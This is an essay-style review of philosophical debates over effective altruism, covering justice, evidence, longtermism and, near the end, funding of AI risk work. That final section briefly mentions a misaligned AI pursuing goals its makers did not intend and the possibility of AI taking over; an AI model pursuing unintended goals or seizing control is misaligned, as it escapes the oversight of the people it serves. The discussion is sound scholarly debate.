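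When used against the rest of Crary's argument, the dilemma assumes the ranking she denies. A "better bet" is one with more expected good, so identifying it requires a common scale for nets and campaigns. Crary can accept that the evidence doesn't favour the campaign on that scale and still say that justice requires people to support it. Chappell anticipates this reply and says that critics who can't offer a credible estimate in favour of fighting injustice are really objecting to the aim of doing more good rather than less, whatever the cause. Crary does object to that aim, at least as effective altruists understand it, so Chappell has identified their disagreement but hasn't resolved it.

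The editors say in a blog post that effective altruists can't address "historically sedimented structural injustices" because their metrics can't quantify them. Chappell complains that the editors never explain why. Effective altruists make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, so he wants to know why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate. Crary's article does try to explain this. A critic could also reply that nobody can estimate how bad either extinction or racism is.

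Chappell finds a claim in the book's introduction easier to rebut. The editors say that effective altruism supports some of the structures that cause suffering, "thereby undermining its efforts" to do the most good (p. xxv). Chappell objects that supporting such structures doesn't necessarily undermine those efforts. Even the best possible structures, such as democracy, probably cause some suffering, and replacing a worse one may take too many resources or be too risky. If a reform prevents 100 units of suffering but prolongs a system that causes 30 more, it still reduces suffering by 70. The editors need to argue that such reforms prolong more suffering than they prevent. Crary is more careful, since she treats it as an open possibility that reforms will make things worse.

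Chappell sets aside how the movement behaves in practice, calling such sociological questions "of limited philosophical interest". But a donor deciding whether to trust a charity evaluator needs to know whether the evaluator follows the principles Chappell defends.

### Injustice and what the rich owe

Gruen quotes MacAskill's view that effective altruists would be unlikely to focus on rectifying an injustice if they believed that some other action "would do more good overall". She says this clearly shows effective altruism's "inability to acknowledge injustice as bad". That doesn't follow, as Chappell points out. MacAskill's remark implies only that fighting injustice lacks lexical priority, meaning that it doesn't outrank every other good, however large. Someone can think injustice is very bad and still put saving a thousand lives first.

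Gruen could make a better objection from Crary's point in the debate that effective altruists start from the present distribution of wealth and ask how to relieve poverty, without first asking whether that distribution came from "grievous injustice". If it did, some of what rich donors call giving is repayment. A thief who has taken £4,000 still owes it to the victim after sending it to a charity that will make better use of it than the victim would.

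Chappell suggests that people could meet their special obligations of justice first and then pursue effective altruism with what is left. But he supposes that these obligations are limited and not too demanding. If Crary is right about how the rich world got its money, they could be very large, and little might be left for effective altruism. Chappell himself sympathizes with the utilitarian view that it is always better to help people more. He also thinks that neglecting the global poor for the sake of local justice could itself be unjust, for instance if Americans protected their compatriots from racism but left more Nigerians to suffer from malaria as a result.

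Chappell argues similarly about fairness between groups. Oxfam GB's chief executive had said that working only where schooling is cheap, such as in Bangladesh, would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell imagines that the same budget could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Some children go without schooling either way, and choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. This argument is convincing if only individuals matter, but less so to someone who thinks that the South Sudanese children have a stronger claim because they face higher barriers.

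Crary also accuses effective altruism of an anti-democratic bent, because it shapes policy with little accountability. A forum post, *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, asks how effective altruists can both neglect politics and meddle in it. A book summary in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices* describes a dilemma they may face. Philanthropists who want to maximise welfare abroad can try to influence another country's political institutions, which is arguably undemocratic, or they can stick to offsetting the harm those institutions do. Crary's preference for grassroots groups would ease the problem where the groups belong to the country concerned, but foreign donors would still choose which ones to fund. Chappell has since debated the politics of philanthropy with the philosopher Samuel Arnold in *Questioning Beneficence*, by Arnold,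 Brennan and colleagues.

### Singer and Crary on evidence

Much of the July 2024 debate was about what counts as evidence. Crary said effective altruists use "reason" and "evidence" as technical terms for randomised trials, or something similar, combined with the metrics of welfare economics. She called trials the gold standard, but said a good trial doesn't guarantee that a programme will work elsewhere. She said specialists in development and implementation already knew this when two people with no experience of philanthropy founded GiveWell. Singer answered that the trials GiveWell relies on take place in the real world and that experienced researchers run them.

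Singer also denied that only trials count as evidence. He admitted that he didn't know much about the groups in the Global South that Crary wanted funders to support, but said that effective altruists would back them if they had "some prospect of success". Gruen, speaking from the audience, pointed out that there is no proof in advance that an ambitious project will succeed, and that its organisers need the money before they can produce any. Singer replied that there can still be evidence about its chances. He wanted to know how people who want to overthrow global capitalism would do it and what would replace it. Crary replied that effective altruists' grants show no sign of this openness, and gave the protests at Standing Rock and the Fridays for Future climate movement as examples of what they overlook. One exception is criminal justice reform, which, according to the forum post, effective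 altruists backed until they judged other work more effective.

Another questioner asked who should decide what is effective. Singer said the people who receive the aid should decide whether they are better off. Pettigrew suggests in his review that the movement doesn't quite meet this standard, because it puts much more effort into maximising QALYs than into asking people what they want. He does mention GiveDirectly, a charity long favoured by GiveWell, which gives poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda cash to spend as they like.

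When Singer described a broader, humbler movement, Crary said that he sounded reasonable but was no longer describing effective altruism, and asked what was still distinctive about it. Chappell (2024), in *'Open to Debate' Singer/Crary EA debate*, says she poses a dilemma in which effective altruists either accept only randomised trials or have nothing distinctive to offer. He calls her "intellectually incurious" and sides with Singer, who said that nobody rated charities by their impact before GiveWell. Chappell adds that Charity Navigator, an older evaluator, looked at financial measures such as overheads, which don't measure what a programme achieves.

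Crary's position was a little broader than Chappell allows, since she spoke of trials "or similar". But he is right that effective altruism would still be distinctive if it accepted a wider range of evidence. An effective altruist who consults historians and activists still compares unrelated causes by how much good a donation would do, and most donors don't. Crary objects to that comparison in her philosophical critique, but she and Singer hardly discussed it.

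Weltman complains that the book, too, passes over the main scholarly defences. It never mentions Amy Berg's "Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?", which addresses the question on which the debate ended, or articles by Iason Gabriel and Theron Pummer. It barely engages with McMahan, though Crary's article cites both him and Brian Berkey's reply to the institutional critique. Pummer's absence matters most for the chapters on Esther and Fred. He argues that it can be wrong to give to the less effective of two charities even when giving nothing would have been permissible. Anyone who defends a donor's gift towards Esther's diagnosis needs to answer this argument.

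## Longtermism and the claims of the present

A donor who compares one pig's medical care with the lives of children abroad can also ask about people who don't exist yet. Longtermists think those people should count for a great deal. MacAskill's case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has three premises:

1. Future people matter morally.
2. There may be a vast number of them.
3. What we do now can affect whether they live and how well.

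These premises lead him to longtermism. He and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a stronger version, in which improving the long-term future comes before everything else.

Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction this century, and that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million.

1 trillion × 0.000001 = 1 million lives.

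A donor would have to save a million people today to match that. But this comparison assumes that a life that never begins is a loss, like a death. Many people instead have the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad, so they would not count the million future lives as a benefit.

The calculation also assumes that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. If every century, for ever, carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity could expect 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more centuries. A project that removed all of this century's risk would raise that to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. With a 1% risk per century, the same project would raise 99 centuries to 100, so it gains one century either way. It can gain millions of years only if the risk is serious now and tiny later. This is why the claim that we live at an unusually dangerous time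 matters so much to longtermists such as Toby Ord, who founded effective altruism with MacAskill.

### The coda and Crary's article

The book says little about longtermism. According to Weltman, only Sanbonmatsu's chapter 15 discusses it in detail, and the editors' coda addresses it only in very broad terms. Halteman's chapter 6 touches on it. In a harsher review, Chappell describes the coda as mere sneering.

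Crary makes the fuller case against both the weaker and the stronger version of longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*, spring 2023). She finds longtermists' treatment of animals particularly objectionable, but refers readers to the coda on that point.

Greaves and MacAskill leave animals out of their argument as a simplification, and guess that including them would probably not change their results by more than one or two orders of magnitude. But including them might also make the total value of the future negative. If people go on farming animals as they do now, each extra century of human survival brings another century of factory farms, and someone who counts the welfare of farmed animals may wonder whether a longer future is better.

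### Adding up future lives

Crary's first objection is that longtermists compare well-being across millions of years from the detached standpoint she rejects in her philosophical critique. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how the number of people and the quality of their lives affect the value of an outcome, has many famous puzzles. Crary thinks philosophers create these puzzles by asking the question so abstractly.

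Chappell replies that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. Most of his readers already agree with Singer about distance in space. If someone buries poison that will leak in 200 years, the children it harms will be as real as children alive today.

This is a good argument for the first premise, but Crary doesn't deny it. She wants a just and livable future too, and says that environmental and anti-racist movements were fighting for one long before longtermism. She objects to adding up future people's well-being and weighing the total against present needs. Chappell's comparison with space can't answer that objection, because Crary objects to such sums even when everyone counted is alive today.

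She also thinks the dispute over neutrality is empty, because there is no coherent abstract question about whether creating happy lives is a moral gain. On her view, longtermists who answer "yes" haven't made a meaningful claim, but she doesn't claim that new happy lives are neutral either. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* lists her article and the book among works according to which longtermism would be false even if there were many more future people, and no discovery about extinction risk could change Crary's mind on this point.

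Chappell argues mainly against people who accept neutrality. He says their view implies that a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for everyone alive today could make up for human extinction. Some add that miserable new lives are bad even though happy ones are neutral. Chappell says that for them, voluntary extinction would seem to be the best possible outcome, since it removes every risk of misery and loses nothing. He points out that they should still care about the long-term future, because it might contain suffering on an enormous scale. That makes them longtermists of a sort, though they would work to prevent terrible futures instead of extinction.

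Chappell prefers a middle view, on which new happy lives are good but existing people have a stronger claim. In a later essay on future generations, he gives the example of someone who sees a child drowning and decides to have an extra child instead of helping. Nobody thinks that is an adequate substitute. Valuing new lives also doesn't oblige anyone to have children, just as valuing the lives of dialysis patients doesn't oblige anyone to give up a kidney.

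These arguments don't quite answer Crary, who rejects the question that all these views address, but they do raise some difficulty for her. Suppose everyone alive freely agreed to have no children and lived out a comfortable life. Most people would think that something had gone badly wrong, and it is hard to believe that this thought has no basis. Crary could perhaps explain it by what we owe to earlier generations who worked for a better world, without relying on calculations about trillions of future people.

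### People alive now

Crary also objects to longtermism's priorities. If trillions of lives depend on avoiding extinction, a disaster that kills millions but leaves survivors can look almost trivial. Her main example is climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming, and Ord writes that 13 degrees would be a global calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Both rank engineered pathogens and AI above climate change. Crary says climate change is already killing and uprooting huge numbers of people, and disproportionately harming racialised and Indigenous groups.

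Crary also makes an objection that longtermists could accept. Ord thinks environmental damage is fairly unlikely to cause extinction directly, and more likely to do so by making politics unstable. Crary can't see why this indirect route makes the damage less urgent. If warming leads to a war that ends humanity, an expected-value calculation should attribute part of that risk to warming. Longtermists could answer that climate work already gets far more money than work on pathogens, so an extra pound for climate work does less good. That would affect where to give, but it wouldn't show that the danger from warming is small.

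Crary also gives the example of Nick Beckstead, who argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. His original conclusion does seem to follow if he is right about productivity and if effects on the distant future outweigh everything else.

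Chappell's middle view gives existing people extra weight, but this doesn't remove the worry, because very large numbers of future people can still outweigh them. If an existing person counts 1,000 times as much as a future one, the project that saves a million future lives in expectation is worth as much as saving 1,000 people today. If the weight is 10,000, it is worth as much as saving 100. A donor who could instead save 200 people for certain should choose the project in the first case and the 200 people in the second. But if the future might hold 100 trillion people, the project is the better choice at either weight. Chappell says that even the weaker reasons can add up to a very high priority.

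Chappell has a better answer in a footnote, where he cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. They argue that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is likely to be cost-effective even counting only the benefits to people alive today. Where that is true, nobody has to choose between the present and the future. In a later essay, Chappell adds that societies spend only a negligible share of their income on reducing such risks, so they can spend more without first working out the ideal balance. That is convincing as advice to governments, but less so as an answer to someone who watched effective altruists move their own money from bed nets to extinction risk.

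Crary's further claim that longtermists leave economic and political institutions unexamined is too sweeping. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) propose giving significant weight to very long-term effects when evaluating institutions, and suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Crary could still object that Schmidt and Barrett judge institutions by their effects. But her criticism that MacAskill and Ord consider only climate policies that fit within the present economy doesn't apply to all longtermists.

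### Almost any means

Crary's most alarming objection is that, on this view, avoiding extinction would be so important that it "would justify almost any means". Suppose a government could lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 by killing a million people. With a trillion future lives at stake, the expected gain is ten million lives, ten times the number killed. Crary grants that many longtermists oppose such measures, but says they offer frighteningly few safeguards against this reasoning.

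Singer (2021) expresses a similar fear in *The Hinge of History*. He notes that Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise its people in his name, yet Lenin and Stalin used his vision of history's goal to justify their crimes. Singer doesn't accuse any longtermist of wanting atrocities. He recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thinks enabling people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely to help as almost anything else, and will have been worth doing even if this isn't a decisive moment in history.

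Readers who discussed the essay online found two weak points. One reader doubted that fighting poverty lowers extinction risk as much as research aimed at that risk, and Singer offers no evidence that it does. Another said that someone could have used the same warning against the young Singer, since a person who takes the suffering of billions of animals seriously might also commit terrible crimes to stop it. Singer can defend his advice as a precaution against fanaticism, but he should admit that the precaution may have a downside.

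Crary thinks Singer doesn't go nearly far enough, because he would drop the obsession with extinction but keep effective altruism's way of judging what is good, which is her main target. She also describes him as sceptical that we live at a uniquely important time. In the essay he is more open to the idea than that, calling it wild but saying it could be true.

Chappell replies to the objection about means, though he is writing about effective altruism in general. Effective altruists needn't be consequentialists, so they can accept moral limits on harming people and refuse to kill even for an immensely valuable future. Crary is therefore wrong if she means that, for longtermists, the value of the future is enough by itself to justify atrocities.

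A utilitarian can have only practical reasons for respecting such limits, and very large stakes may outweigh those reasons. Many people who aren't utilitarians also think that large enough stakes override the limits. Pettigrew, for instance, thinks it would be permissible to kill one person, and that perhaps he even should, if that would certainly save a billion. Longtermists discuss numbers far above a billion. Chappell could say that the limits hold whatever the stakes, or that only a near-certain benefit can override them, but he defends neither view in his discussion of longtermism. A rule against killing also doesn't protect people whom funders leave to die. A foundation could move its whole malaria budget to extinction research without breaking such a rule.

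### Revolution and longtermism as bets

Effective altruists often reject revolutionary politics because it has little chance of success and could end in disaster. In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Pettigrew points out that longtermist projects share both features. They slightly raise an already tiny chance of a wonderful future, and a very long future could also turn out terrible.

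Suppose a donor could fund a project that is certain to save 1,000 lives. The same money could instead support a revolutionary movement with 10 million lives at stake, or a longtermist project with a trillion lives at stake. Either of the last two would slightly raise the chances of both a very good outcome and an equally bad one.

| | Revolution | Longtermist project |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful estimate: added chance of the good outcome | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in a billion |
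| Hopeful estimate: added chance of the bad outcome | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected gain | 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 lives | 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 lives |
| Cautious estimate: added chance of the good outcome | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in a billion |
| Cautious estimate: added chance of the bad outcome | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in a billion |
| Expected gain | 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 lives | 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 lives |

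Both bets beat the safe project on the hopeful estimates but lose to it on the cautious ones. Nobody can measure a difference of one in a billion, so the ranking depends on which guess the donor starts from. An effective altruist who is hopeful about longtermism but cautious about revolution needs to explain why. The history of revolutions gives some grounds for caution, but longtermists have no comparable record of preventing extinctions.

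The comparison also works against revolutionaries, who can't dismiss longtermism as a gamble on tiny probabilities if they defend their own politics in the same way.

People have to list the possible futures before they can estimate how likely each one is. Pettigrew suspects that longtermists take their list mostly from a few prominent people and from science fiction. There is no reason to think that these sources cover the possibilities evenly. Novelists, artists and radical movements imagine societies organised very differently, and some of the movements build small versions that people can study, such as communes and off-grid communities. A longtermist who has only considered extinction and a flourishing civilisation might rank projects differently after adding a third possibility, in which humanity survives for a million years and keeps factory farming throughout.

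### Artificial intelligence

These arguments affect grants most directly in AI. In chapter 6, Halteman says a reasonable person could think that "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years" costs too much when the same millions could help elsewhere. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He adds that disadvantaged communities of the future have interests too, and that it may still be wise to spend something on the risk. AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote, and fifty years now looks like a long estimate. This weakens the part of his objection that depends on the danger being remote, but a donor still needs to know whether a particular grant would reduce the danger.

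Chappell doubts that misaligned AI will take over the world, but compares work on the risk to safety engineering at a nuclear reactor, which is sensible even if a meltdown is unlikely. Crary suspects that longtermists rank AI above climate change partly because they can address it with tools they already have.

At the 2024 Open to Debate event, she went further and said that longtermist funders were rushing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, while calling it a key risk. As a result, she said, they were paying for research to protect the world from their own systems. She named nobody there, but her 2023 article mentions two wealthy supporters of longtermist work, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Both invested in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021.

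So the charge has some basis, although investing in a company is not the same as rushing to build its product, and many longtermists own no part of an AI company. An investor might also believe that others will build the technology anyway and that it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Either way, a funder with a stake in an AI company has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to prefer research that makes the company's systems safer over research that might show the company should stop building them.
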